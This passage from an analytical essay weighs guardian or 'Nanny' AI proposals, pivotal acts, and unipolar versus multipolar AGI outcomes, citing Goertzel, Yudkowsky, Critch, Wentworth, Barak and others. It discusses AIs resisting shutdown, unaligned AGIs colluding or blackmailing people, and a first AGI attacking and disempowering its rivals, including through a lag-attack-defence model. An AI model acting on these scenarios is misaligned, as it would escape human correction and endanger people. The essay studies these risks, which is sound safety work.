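An off switch would help if people noticed a mistake, but the Nanny might not have one. Goertzel raises the possibility that somebody could discover a fatal flaw soon after launch and nobody could undo it. Openness to criticism is meant to reduce this risk, although Goertzel admits that the Nanny might misread that goal too.

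Goertzel points out that if the developers had a secret override, anyone who suspected it existed might capture and torture them to get the password. An openly declared off switch could also be seized. It lets whoever controls it correct the guardian, but an attacker could use it to disable the guardian without having to defeat it. Goertzel hopes that open, international and democratic development would make a hidden override less likely, but it would not remove this trade-off.

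There is also the technical obstacle that an AI with almost any task has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't finish the task once it is off. Yudkowsky reports that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that lets people shut it down but doesn't try to get itself shut down.

### What even a minimal guardian needs

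A guardian AI that only stops dangerous AI systems would in practice need most of the same powers as one that runs the world, though it sounds much less frightening.

To stop a dangerous project, a guardian AI first has to find it. Yudkowsky expects that about two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to do so. He expects progressively weaker groups to follow, each needing a smaller share of the world's computing power. A guardian that at first needs to watch a few large data centres would therefore end up watching ordinary offices and perhaps homes.

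After finding a project, the guardian may have to stop it against the will of its owners, some of whom may be states with armies. Goertzel accepts that a Nanny would require something like a world government. This could come about if one party installed the Nanny without asking anyone else, or if the most powerful governments cooperated far more closely than they do now. The guardian would also have to stop potential rivals from catching up, so that it remained stronger than everyone else. A machine that can do this could also steer the future. Even a guardian with minimal aims would have this power, so people would have to trust that its aims would not change.

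In the earlier example of 1,000 AI systems that are each 99% reliable, a guardian facing separate attacks had to stop about 99% of them to give people a 90% chance of safety. If stopping an attack requires both detecting the attacker and overpowering it, and these can fail independently, the guardian must succeed at each about 99.5% of the time.

#### Could a weaker AI do the job?

Yudkowsky argues that there is no "pivotal weak act", meaning one that is powerful enough to protect the world but needs only an AI too weak to be a threat. He reasons that if an act is simple enough for people to carry out themselves, they should do it now rather than wait for AGI. If it is beyond them, they need an AI that can think of things they can't, and such an AI is dangerous. Checking its plan before it acts would not make it safe, because people would not be able to work out all the consequences.

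The argument has a possible gap, because a large number of fairly simple AI systems might do tasks that are easy to understand but far too laborious for people, such as checking camera footage from every data centre in the world. Turchin takes this approach in *Narrow AI Nanny*, objecting that Goertzel's Nanny is superintelligent and therefore hard to control. The paper proposes a global surveillance state run by narrow AI (AI with a limited range of abilities), which would act as an "AI police" to prevent anyone from creating a superintelligence.

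This may solve the problem of detection, but not the problem of force. Yudkowsky would probably reply that the main obstacle is other powerful actors who don't want to be stopped, and that surveillance doesn't make them give in. A narrow AI Nanny would therefore need the support of governments that together are strong enough to enforce its findings. It would also be a surveillance state, and so open to abuse.

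#### Alignment that has to work the first time

People usually make complicated machines safe by letting them fail and then fixing them. Yudkowsky thinks this won't work for an AI strong enough for a pivotal act, because a serious failure could kill everyone. Its developers would have to train it in conditions where it can't do much harm, then rely on its good behaviour carrying over to conditions where it can. They also couldn't practise the act itself, such as burning all GPUs, because the rest of the world would notice the first failed attempt.

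Goertzel is more optimistic. One of the main premises of the AI Nanny proposal is that a Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that reliably brings about a good Singularity. The Nanny is ordered not to redesign itself repeatedly, so it doesn't have to keep its goals intact through those changes. But according to *Nanny AI*, a wiki entry on the proposal, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon think that a safe Nanny would require solutions to most or all of the same problems as a fully friendly AI.

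Their objection is convincing for at least part of the Nanny's work. Even if the Nanny never changes its own code, it has to apply its goals to a changing world for two centuries. It has to decide what counts as a dangerous technology, or what a majority would oppose "if they knew", in situations its makers never imagined. An error in either judgment would be serious because the Nanny controls the robots.

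Goertzel's optimism also depended on the AI having goals that programmers write down explicitly. He conceded that the task might be much harder for a system modelled closely on the brain if its designers understood it poorly. Today's AI systems are closer to that harder case, since developers train large neural networks and can't simply read or edit their goals. Yudkowsky likewise says that, with modern machine learning, nobody knows a general way to train a particular goal into a system or to verify that it is there.

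### Protection from developers who don't care

Despite these difficulties, a guardian has one great advantage over mild alignment in every system. It needs only one success, and it would protect people even from AI systems whose makers never thought about safety. Yudkowsky compares systems that are merely harmless to a sponge, which is perfectly safe but won't stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

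Goertzel adds that the problem will get worse as technology advances, because people will need less money and intelligence to cause a given amount of damage, and it will become harder to keep track of what everyone is doing. Under a weakest-link rule, both trends reduce safety, because the number of potential attackers grows and the least careful of them becomes more dangerous. Goertzel also considers it impractical to halt technological progress and undesirable to restrict it permanently, so he proposes a temporary guardian.

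Yudkowsky separately argues against relying on many AI systems to keep one another in check. He expects twenty superintelligences with different goals to cooperate and leave humanity out, because they could examine each other's code and humans could not reliably do so. But this argument applies to systems that care nothing for people. If each of the twenty had some lasting care or restraint, their cooperation would not have to harm people.

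How much risk people should accept from a guardian AI depends largely on what they expect to happen without one. Yudkowsky writes that he would accept an AGI that performs a pivotal act if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. This makes sense only if the alternative is almost certain death, which is what he expects. The earlier calculation, with a thousand systems that were each 99% reliable, led to a similar conclusion. Someone who thinks people have a 90% chance of being safe without a guardian should reject Yudkowsky's terms.

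None of the three was campaigning for a guardian in these texts. Bostrom thought a singleton would probably form eventually but could be good, bad or neutral. Goertzel found the Nanny irritating and wanted people to look for better ideas. Yudkowsky believed nobody was on course to build an AI that could safely carry out a pivotal act. The texts date from 2005 to 2022, so they don't show whether the three still held these views in 2026.

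### The harm that a plan can do

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) argues that planning a pivotal act is dangerous even if nobody carries it out. He considers an organisation that intends to use AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force. Force here includes hacking, physical sabotage, threats, and automated media campaigns to close down competitors by legal means.

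Such an organisation would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an opponent. Critch expects outsiders to stop cooperating with them. As the team grew, its members would begin to distrust one another, because new colleagues with ordinary opinions might look like potential traitors. If the team obtained a powerful technology, it would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could defend themselves.

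Competitors would probably hear about the plan, if only from employees who changed jobs, and would have reason to fear for their property and even their physical safety. Critch expects them to race harder and take more risks. Each might want to decide how the world handles AI instead of leaving this to a company that has planned to attack them.

Extending the earlier calculation suggests how large this harm could be. Suppose there are 100 AI systems that are each 99% reliable, which gives people a 37% chance of safety, and that a plan for a guardian makes developers hurry, so that reliability falls to 98%. If nobody builds the guardian, the chance of safety is only 13%. If somebody builds one that has an even chance of stopping all attacks and never harms anyone, the chance is 57%. The plan therefore improves people's chances only if it is more than 54% likely to produce such a guardian.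 A plan that is likely to fail can do more harm than good, although these numbers are invented and the effects Critch describes are predictions rather than measurements.

A supporter of pivotal acts might reply that developers are racing anyway, so one more reason to hurry would make little difference. That is plausible in a fierce race, but less so if the developers still trust one another enough to share safety research or agree on limits, because a plan to attack the others would end that cooperation. In 2022 Critch found it comforting that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to have such intentions.

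### Whether anyone would give the order

A developer with a capable and obedient AI might never use it for a pivotal act. If AI improves gradually, the first AGI won't be able to destroy the world's chips overnight with tiny machines. It would have to hack into rival projects and then monitor everybody to prevent new ones. A half-successful attempt could lead to war between nuclear powers. Company managers may not have the nerve for this, and they would probably be breaking the law. A government might be more willing, but its attempt would be more likely to provoke a military response. Much also depends on whether the developer's lead over its rivals is long enough.

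People who make this argument often add that a world with many powerful AI systems will end in disaster because whoever attacks first wins. Although a first strike that defeated all rivals for good would itself be a pivotal act, the two claims can both be true if the strike would also do terrible harm. Decent people would then put it off, and somebody with fewer scruples might strike first. This is a problem for the guardian proposal, because the guardian that comes into existence may belong to whoever was least troubled by the harm.

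A small group of governments that control the most powerful AI systems might instead agree to stop further development and use their systems to enforce the agreement. It is somewhat encouraging that the nuclear powers have so far avoided nuclear war with one another, but there are only nine of them. An agreement would be much harder to reach once dozens of groups had AGI.

### Regulation as a substitute

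Critch accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that one of the other projects probably will cause it if the world lets them all continue. But he rejects the conclusion that the first successful developer must destroy its rivals' hardware, because other people can act too. Before a company reaches AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who hadn't taken the danger seriously. They could then help bring in regulation.

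Critch would even like humanity to have weapons that disable computer hardware without hurting people, for use against an AI that has escaped or a state that is developing AGI recklessly. One option is a non-nuclear device that destroys electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. But he doesn't want AGI developers to be the ones planning to build them.

In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak pivotal act exists. He proposes that many people and institutions could change humanity's course through many separate acts. He thinks this would create less dangerous relations between laboratories and armed forces than one laboratory's plan to do everything alone. He says this approach would require solving a great many coordination problems, and does not claim that humanity will solve them.

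Goertzel doubts that governments could manage it, because they are slow and because China and Russia would probably see an opportunity if the United States stopped developing AI. Yudkowsky thinks that even an agreement among all the large developers would only gain time, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere.

Like a minimal guardian, regulators must be able to find dangerous projects and stop them. But people can repeal a bad law or dismiss a bad inspector, so regulation doesn't require an AI that is right the first time. This is a large advantage as long as building a dangerous AI requires a huge data centre, which inspectors can find. If small groups could one day build a dangerous AI on ordinary computers, regulators would need surveillance on the scale of Goertzel's Nanny, and probably powerful AI systems to run it.

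## If one AI in ten is aligned: one system or many

A guardian AI makes sense only if its makers have a good chance of aligning it. If the chance is one in ten, a single system that nobody can stop would probably be a disaster, and people might be safer among many powerful systems, a few of which would be on their side.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein pose this choice in *The Polarity Problem*. In their thought experiment, each new AGI has a 10% chance of having values aligned with humanity's. In a unipolar world, one AGI defeats all the others and becomes superintelligent, and there is a 10% chance that it is aligned. In a multipolar world, many superintelligent AGIs compete and cooperate, and by the law of large numbers about a tenth of them are aligned.

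Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer the multipolar world. People might survive there even if each AGI is unlikely to be aligned, as long as the aligned ones form a "critical mass". People might also gain some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do in international politics. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that AGIs might fight long and pointless wars in which people die as bystanders. If such wars are likely enough, humanity might do better to gamble once on a single AGI. They tentatively still favor the multipolar world, but do not estimate how likely the wars are.

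*Sufficiently many Godzillas as an alignment strategy*, a forum post about nearly the same choice, gives another reason to prefer the population. Aligned AGIs would all work towards the same end, while the unaligned ones would have many different goals, so a united minority might win. One reader who disagreed gave humanity an almost 10% chance of surviving a single AGI and about zero in any mixed population, whether it had one aligned system in ten or a thousand in ten thousand. Another expected war, and argued that an unaligned AGI without enemies might keep people alive because they are useful to it, but that one fighting aligned AGIs could torture people as blackmail.

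Much of this disagreement is about whether the weakest-link rule or the best-shot rule applies. If any single unaligned AGI can kill everyone, the weakest-link rule applies, and people have no hope when ninety AGIs out of a hundred are unaligned. If a few strong allies can protect people and provide for them, the best-shot rule is closer to the truth, and ten aligned AGIs may be plenty.

### How many allies people need

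Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't say how large the critical mass must be. Its size matters a great deal because chance has much less effect on the result when the population is large. The table shows the probability that people have enough aligned systems under two invented thresholds.

| Share of aligned systems that people need | One system | Ten systems | A hundred systems |
|---|---|---|---|
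| At least 5%, if each system has its own independent 10% chance | 10% | 65% | 98% |
| At least 20%, if each system has its own independent 10% chance | 10% | 26% | 0.2% |
| Either share, if all systems succeed or fail together | 10% | 10% | 10% |

With a hundred independent systems, about ten will be aligned. People are almost certainly safe if they need five aligned systems to protect them, and almost certainly lost if they need twenty. Someone who thinks that aligned systems must be in the majority should therefore prefer the single system, even though it has only a one-in-ten chance of being aligned.

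The threshold depends partly on the unaligned systems' goals. An AGI that is indifferent to people and busy elsewhere is much less dangerous than one that is planning to attack them, but the thought experiment counts both in the unaligned 90%. If most of the unaligned systems had some restraint, a few aligned ones might be enough.

### Failures that systems share

The first two rows of the table assume that each AI has an independent 10% chance of being aligned. But people who give an AI a 10% chance of being aligned may mean that all developers will use roughly the same method, and that this method has a 10% chance of working. One reply to *Sufficiently many Godzillas as an alignment strategy* says that in many people's models, either all the AGIs turn out aligned or none do, and the 10% expresses ignorance about which. In that case, a thousand systems give people the same 10% chance of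 having an aligned AI as one system does.

The truth could also be a mixture. Suppose a shared method has about a 10% chance of working, and each system is 90% likely to be aligned if it works and 1% likely if it doesn't. Each system's overall chance of being aligned is again about 10%. Among a hundred such systems, the chance that at least one is aligned is 67%, but the chance that at least ten are aligned is still only about 10%. More systems would help here only if one or two aligned systems were enough.

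Having several unrelated methods would help more. If five developers each use a different method, and each method has an independent 10% chance of working, there is a 41% chance that at least one works. The number of copies each developer runs of its system doesn't change that figure.

People disagree about how alike AGIs would be. A commenter on *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, a 2025 essay by the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak, expects them to be far more alike than people are, because the most powerful AGI can copy itself until it occupies most of the available computing power. If alignment fails, they argue, different AGIs will be misaligned for the same reason. Another commenter largely agrees, but thinks developers can make a real difference to an AI's values by training it on specially made data. Systems from the same company would then be more alike than systems from different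 companies, and the number of independent chances of alignment would be closer to the number of companies than to the number of systems.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would like AGIs to have different weaknesses, so that an attacker can't defeat them all in the same way. This variety makes it less likely that every system fails, but they admit that it might also make it harder to align them all with the same strategy.

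#### Systems that watch one another

In *Godzilla Strategies* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues against the related hope that AI systems can keep one another in check. He compares this to asking Godzilla to stop Mega-Godzilla from terrorising Japan. His targets include plans in which one AI oversees another, two AIs debate each other, or a roughly aligned AI helps design its successor.

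Wentworth objects that such plans are brittle. People need an AI overseer only because they can't spot the relevant problems themselves, so if the overseer fails, nobody will notice the mistake or be able to correct it. Fixing each known way the plan could fail doesn't help enough, because something unexpected will go wrong in a contest between two systems that nobody understands.

Several readers replied that engineers routinely build reliable systems out of unreliable parts. Many servers use memory that can correct one wrong bit and detect two, and large storage systems keep three copies of everything. Wentworth answered that error-correcting codes rest on a very well-understood theory of information, and that alignment has no such theory. Another reader pointed out that safety engineering relies on failures being mostly independent. If three safeguards each miss one attack in ten, only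 one attack in a thousand gets past all three when their failures are independent, but one in ten does when they all have the same blind spot.

This weakens Wentworth's case against systems that really are different, but it strengthens his case against copies. An AI that oversees a copy of itself may well miss the faults they share. Wentworth also noted that an extra safeguard helps only if it can't cause a failure, and a powerful AI overseer can cause one.

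One commenter made a different argument for having several systems. Weaker parties usually do better when stronger ones compete for their support. Shoppers gain from rival companies, voters from rival politicians, and small states from superpowers that want them as allies. The commenter also rejected the comparison between one monster and two, because if total computing power is fixed, the choice is between one double-sized monster and two smaller ones. With two, people can help the one that treats them better.

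Wentworth replied that people's help would be worth very little to systems so much stronger than they are. This is also a problem for the coalitions that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope for. Small states have ports, votes and trade to offer their allies, and people have something comparable to offer as long as they run the power stations and chip factories and decide which AI systems to use. Once AI systems could do all this without them, the argument from competition would be much weaker, unless some of the systems cared about people for their own sake.

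#### Whether one in ten is realistic

In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept part of the argument for building many AIs. They say that if people knew how to make one AI in ten good, they could build a great many different AIs, and the good ones might strike a deal that secured a tenth of the universe for humanity. But they see no chance of reaching that rate with current methods, because caring about people in the right way is a very narrow target and developers can't reliably train a chosen goal into a system. In their view, a thousand AIs would have a thousand slightly different strange goals, none of which requires happy and free people.

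Yudkowsky and Soares argue that all AI systems would share the same failure. If each AI had an independent 0.1% chance of being good, a thousand of them would have a 63% chance of including at least one good one. But if nobody knows how to make an AI good, building more of them doesn't help. A reader who finds this too pessimistic has to believe that current training succeeds at least occasionally, and that its successes would last as the systems became more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares would not accept an AI's friendly assurances early on as evidence of that. Their standard is also demanding, since they want people to flourish permanently. Building an AI that merely shows restraint may be easier.

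### Many systems against one hostile one

In the thought experiment, nine systems out of ten are unaligned. Having many systems looks much better if most of them are safe and only the occasional one is not. The blog post *"Redundant" AI alignment* models that case with n AI systems, each with a capability drawn at random from the same distribution. If a system goes out of control, the others try to shut it down, and they succeed if their combined strength exceeds its capability.

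The result depends on how their strength combines. If only the strongest of the other systems counts, the most capable AI can always escape, and adding more systems doesn't help. It may even make things worse, if very capable systems are more likely to go out of control. If the others can simply add up their capabilities, even the strongest system soon has little chance against them all. Between these cases, the post assumes that M cooperating systems lose some of their strength to the difficulty of working together. Their combined strength is

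a × M^(−c) × (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_M)

where the x's are their capabilities and c is the cost of collaboration, from zero (none) to one (so high that cooperation is useless). The factor a is below one if escaping is easier than capturing.

For example, nine equal systems with a capability of 1 and a c of 0.5 have a combined strength of 3. The post's typical value for a is about 0.37, because a system that intends to escape can hide this until the best moment. Multiplying by a reduces the nine systems' strength to 1.1, so they can barely control a tenth system of the same capability. Ninety-nine such systems could control one that is about 3.7 times as capable as each of them.

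The post then runs the model with a range of guesses for these numbers and an average 5% chance that a system goes out of control. Early on, when capabilities are still fairly similar, the chance of catastrophe is at most 15% with ten systems and at most 1% with two hundred (at 95% confidence, given the guesses). Later, after repeated improvements have spread the systems' capabilities further apart, the chance is still quite likely to exceed 10%, even with two hundred systems. The post therefore recommends having many systems mainly for the early stage. The model assumes that capabilities are independent and that errant systems don't help one another, and both assumptions make large numbers of systems look safer than they may be.

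#### Barak on surviving a hostile superintelligence

Barak reaches a similar view without a formal model. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, he argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, because the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to others. His example is North Korea, which has more than fifty nuclear bombs, according to estimates he cites. Two hundred years ago a state with those weapons might have ruled the world, but today North Korea is poor and isolated. Barak agrees that people would be doomed if the only superintelligence wanted to destroy humanity.

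Barak uses computing power as a rough measure of intelligence and divides it into three uses: attacking people, defending them, and making money. Societies are fairly safe today because they spend far more on defence and policing than criminals, terrorists and rogue states spend on attacks. Barak expects them to stay fairly safe as long as defenders also keep a large lead in intelligence. He concedes that AI may help attackers more than defenders, but not infinitely more. He also thinks that difficulty rises steeply for the largest attacks, since it is much harder to kill a thousand people in one attack than in many small ones.

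This argument doesn't show that the population in the thought experiment would be safe. If ten systems out of a hundred defend people, five attack them and 85 just make money, the defenders outnumber the attackers two to one. If all ninety unaligned systems attack, they outnumber the defenders nine to one. Barak wrote in reply to a comment on the essay that hostile systems must be completely dominated, with a gap in power more like that between the United States and North Korea than that between the United States and Russia. His position therefore requires systems that defend people or leave them alone to control most of the computing power.

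For good systems to protect people from bad ones, a defence must also exist. Barak expects aligned superintelligences to discover dangerous technologies first, which would give people time to prepare. But discovering a pathogen first doesn't guarantee that anyone can find a vaccine before somebody else releases the pathogen. In a field like this, where attack is easier than defence, even a large majority of good systems might not be enough.

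#### Compliance instead of love

Barak also lowers the standard for a good system. He wants "robust reasonable compliance", which means that the AI follows a detailed specification exactly where it is clear and otherwise follows its spirit, in a way that a jury of ordinary people would find reasonable. It must do this even when an adversary supplies part of its input. He doesn't want AI systems to love humanity and work out from first principles what is best for it, since such an AI might conclude that people need a benevolent dictator.

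In the terms used for mild alignment, compliance is mostly restraint, and care is left to the people who write the specification. A compliant AI could spend nearly all its time doing someone's accounts and still be safe. Compliance is therefore a more modest goal than a guardian's lasting devotion to people, but Barak wants it to be extremely reliable in high-stakes uses and says nobody yet knows how to achieve that.

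Barak accepts two drawbacks of compliance. A compliant AI would not break its orders for a higher moral purpose, so it could not act like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a warning of American missiles was false. Someone could also write a specification that orders an AI to do as much harm as possible, and Barak relies on the defenders' superiority to counter such an AI. Compliance by itself does not protect against whoever controls most of the compliant systems.

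### Whether the first AGI would leave any rivals

So far the comparison has assumed that people could have either world. But the first AGI might disable its rivals before they could defend themselves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein study this race in what they call the lag-attack-defence model, which uses four lengths of time:

- Takeoff time (TT) runs from an AGI's creation until it is pursuing its own goals and is able to plan an attack or a defence.
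- Lag time (LT) is the delay between the start of the first AGI's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an AGI then needs to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long it needs to plan and put in place a defence.

An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has no defence ready. Counting from the start of its own takeoff, the first AGI can attack after TT + AT. The second AGI's defence is ready after LT + TT + DT. Takeoff time appears in both sums and cancels out, so the result is unipolar if

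AT < LT + DT

The second AGI is at a disadvantage because it starts late. If it begins 60 days after the first and needs 3 days to defend itself, it is ready on day 63, long after a 6-day attack has ended. If it begins 15 days late and the attack takes 30 days, it is ready 12 days before the attack ends. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add some uncertainty to these figures, the chance of a unipolar outcome is almost 100% in the first case and about 0.3% in the second.

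#### Where the figure of 0.92 comes from

Nobody knows the real values, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also show how to get an answer from rough beliefs about their order. The first AGI is certain to win if the lag alone is longer than the attack time, or if the defence time alone is. They imagine someone who is confident that the lag will last months, that attack and defence will each take days, and that defence will take about half as long as attack. Such a person might assign these probabilities:

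| Order, from longest to shortest | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Unipolar |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Unipolar |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Unipolar |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Unipolar |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Uncertain |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Uncertain |

The first four rows add up to 0.92. This is a lower bound, because in the last two rows the first AGI may still win if lag and defence together take longer than the attack.

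Almost all of the 0.92 comes from the imagined person's belief that the lag is longer than the attack, since the three rows in which this is true add up to 0.91. The person also expects defence to be quicker than attack, but this hardly helps the second AGI, which hasn't started by the time the attack comes. The figure illustrates the method and is not evidence that a unipolar outcome is likely.

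In the real world, defence might also be slower than attack, which would make things worse for the second AGI. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on cybersecurity research, where attackers seem to have the advantage when both sides invest little. If a program has a hundred flaws and the attacker and defender each find one at random, there is only a 1% chance that the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker found. A defender that finds 95 of the flaws stops the attack 95% of the time, so the advantage may shift to the defender as both sides invest more.

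#### What happens when AGIs can choose

The basic model also assumes that the first AGI attacks as soon as it can, knows that it is first, faces a single rival and never bargains. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax some of these assumptions by letting each AGI weigh its options. If victory is worth 1 and a failed attack is worth 0, an AGI that is 92% sure of winning will attack unless living alongside its rival is worth more than 0.92. If a failed attack is instead worth −5, peace needs to be worth only about 0.52 to prevent an attack. Trade between AGIs, sanctions against attackers and limits on how much an AGI can gain from total control would therefore make an attack less attractive.

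Restraint would have a more direct effect. An AGI that reliably refrained from attacking would not strike even if it were certain to win, however far behind its rivals were. This inference goes beyond the model, which deals with AGIs that seek power, but it shows why mild alignment in whichever system comes first could matter more than the length of its lead.

The number of rivals also matters, because an attacker must beat all of them to rule alone, and an AGI that isn't sure it is first has more reason to defend itself. If the first AGI had an independent 92% chance against each of nine rivals, it would beat them all only 47% of the time. But the objection to the ten-sided die applies here too. If attacks turn out to be quick, they will probably be quick against everyone, and the chance of beating all nine would then be close to 92%.

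Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that AGIs would settle their differences by bargaining. Each would have reason to lie about its strength, and a weaker AGI that made concessions would have no guarantee against a later attack. They allow that bargaining could work if developers design AGIs to tell the truth and keep their agreements with one another.

#### What this means for the first AGI

The two halves of *The Polarity Problem* are in tension. Suppose that a unipolar outcome had a probability of 92% and that the winner had a 10% chance of being aligned. Even if the multipolar world were perfectly safe, people's chance of safety would be at most 17% (0.92 × 0.10 + 0.08). Raising the winner's chance of being aligned to 30% would double that maximum to 36%. The 92% and 10% figures come from illustrations that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein made for separate purposes, but together they suggest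 that anyone who expects the first AGI to win should care most about how that AGI turns out.

The winner might be less likely to be aligned than the average system, though, because alignment may slow a system down and make it reluctant to attack. If the first AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned, and aligned AGIs attack half as often as unaligned ones, about 5% of those that win by attacking will be aligned.

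Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would rather make a multipolar outcome more likely. One of their proposals is to limit the resources available to AGIs. If the first AGI needs 100 days to attack, and the second arrives 51 days after it and needs 50 days to prepare a defence, the first wins by one day. If scarcer resources make attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days and the second AGI is ready on day 126. They also consider adding more AGI projects to shorten the lag between the first and second AGI, but warn that this would make it harder for humanity to decide against building such systems, or to detect and disable the dangerous ones.

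### How long the leading developer stays ahead

Lag time is the only quantity in the model for which there are some relevant data. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of more than fifty tests into a single score for each language model. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Seventeen models held the top position from then until June 2026. Their median lead was about seven weeks, and the longest, held by OpenAI's o1, was 98 days. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, competition has become much fiercer, and the jumps between leading models now come faster but are smaller.

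Seven weeks understates how long a company can stay ahead, because Epoch AI measures each model's lead separately, even when the same company made the next leader. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before losing the top position to o1, so OpenAI led for at least 194 days in a row. GPT-5 lost its lead after 61 days to GPT-5 Pro, another OpenAI model. On Epoch AI's scores, the first model from another company to pass GPT-5 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 103 days after GPT-5's release. Even a slightly higher score also ends a lead, and Epoch AI notes that several leads would be moderately longer if only statistically significant increases counted. GPT-5.5 Pro, the last leader in the data, scored 161.29, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.00, a difference well within the margin of error.

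The gap to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, is longer. Edwards and Emberson reported for Epoch AI in May 2026 that the best of these had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January, compared with three months in an earlier analysis of 2023 to 2025. They count an open model as caught up once the older frontier model is no longer significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the average gap in Epoch AI's data is six months.

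Even this may be too short. Companies don't always release their best models, and open models tend to do worse on private tests, where developers can't practise on the questions. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of public and private tests, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, many of them open-weight, have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

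In the lag-attack-defence model, a lead of seven weeks is short only if attacks are slow. An AGI that could disable its rivals in six weeks would win, however good their defences might have been. If the attack took 90 days, a rival seven weeks behind would survive by preparing a defence in less than 41 days. We therefore can't tell from the data whether the first AGI would win, because nobody knows how long such an attack would take.

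Test scores also don't measure the power to protect people. A guardian needs computing hardware, access to other systems and perhaps the support of a state, and a company can match its competitors' test scores while having several times as much hardware. The data also come from a period when people still directed the development of AI. Bostrom has argued that a small lead could grow if progress speeds up during takeoff. In his example, an AI takes nine months to get from human level to the point where it mostly improves itself, and only three more to become a strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would then finish three months before its nearest rival reached the nine-month point. If the lead were only seven weeks, the rival would be well past that point when the leader finished, and would finish seven weeks later. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's basic model leaves out this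 effect because it assumes that any completed defence works, however much stronger the attacker is.

The figures suggest that a guardian might not keep its lead. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that five more developers would be able to destroy the world about two years after the first. If the gaps of 2026 persisted, competitors would match the guardian's present abilities within weeks or months, and anyone with enough hardware could run a comparable open-weight model some months after that. The guardian would have to keep improving at least as fast as everyone else, maintain a large advantage in resources, or stop others from catching up.

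Short leads also make it hard to concentrate alignment work on "the leading system", because nobody knows which system will lead when it matters. A government that had put all its effort into the leading model of early 2024 would have had to start again with a different one many times by June 2026. To be reasonably sure of an aligned guardian, it would have to align every serious contender, which is close to what supporters of mild alignment want for those systems. The two approaches would still differ over how strong that alignment must be and whether models further behind need it too. Mild alignment at release offers limited protection when those models have open weights, because users can retrain them to remove their restraint. People would still need somebody able to stop the attacks.

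## Whether a small amount of care in AI systems would protect people

Mild alignment would be a much easier goal if people needed only a tiny amount of care from each AI system. That might be enough, because an AI that controlled a whole solar system could leave people a bright, warm planet and still keep almost all of the Sun's energy for itself. The Sun gives off about 380 trillion trillion watts. A trillionth of that is roughly twenty times the power humanity uses today, and half a billionth is about as much as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

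The alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Nate Soares argued in the comments on one of Soares's essays about whether an AI would give up even this much. Both worry about AI, and Christiano thinks an AI takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. They disagree about the narrower claim that an AI with other goals would care so little about people that it would kill them for their atoms.

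### Christiano's case for a trillionth

Christiano measures an AI's kindness by the share of its resources it would use to help existing weak agents get what they want. He asks only whether an otherwise indifferent AI would make a trivial effort to help people, leaving aside AIs that hate people or have a strong desire incompatible with human survival.

Christiano thinks humanity would spend far more than a millionth of its resources on the preferences of whatever weak creatures happened to exist. He says humans kill cows when this helps them achieve something else, but not for arbitrarily small reasons, and they also care a little about what the cows want. Soares and Yudkowsky seem to him to be about 90% confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth of its resources this way. He thinks they therefore have to explain why AIs would be a million times less kind than the only intelligent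 species anyone has observed.

One example is weak evidence, but Christiano thinks the arguments on the other side are weaker still. Such a small amount of kindness uses almost no resources, so neither evolution nor training puts much pressure on a mind to lose it. A mind with many messy preferences also has many chances to end up with a kind one. And developers train AI systems to imitate humans, many of whom are kind, and reward the systems for treating people well.

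Yudkowsky had replied that human kindness came from a long list of accidents, such as people needing to trade favours and understanding others by imagining themselves in their position. Christiano thinks this list helps his own case. If ten unrelated factors each made humans a bit kinder, another kind of mind would probably have its own set of such factors, and humans would be unlikely to be unusually kind. It would be easier to believe that humans are exceptional if their kindness had a single rare cause.

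He finds one objection more convincing. Evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were not very clever, whereas developers keep training AI systems as they become more intelligent. If kindness is a disadvantage during that training, enough training will remove it.

### Soares on the ways to satisfy a preference

Soares concedes that if an AI devotes a trillionth of its resources to existing weak agents in precisely the right way, there is a decent chance that people alive today will have an enjoyable future. But he objects that "satisfying preferences" could mean many things. An AI might grant everyone's wishes, and only the most careful people would wish for things that left them alive and well. It would also have to decide whether a baby's preferences include growing up.

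Soares also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay five dollars to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same five dollars could help them develop into creatures that understand friendship. If humans met a young alien species, he expects that they would teach it about friendship rather than fulfil its desires. Even a preference that takes few resources to satisfy may therefore go unmet, because the same resources could produce something slightly different that looks better. An AI that likes having people around might similarly prefer an edited version of them.

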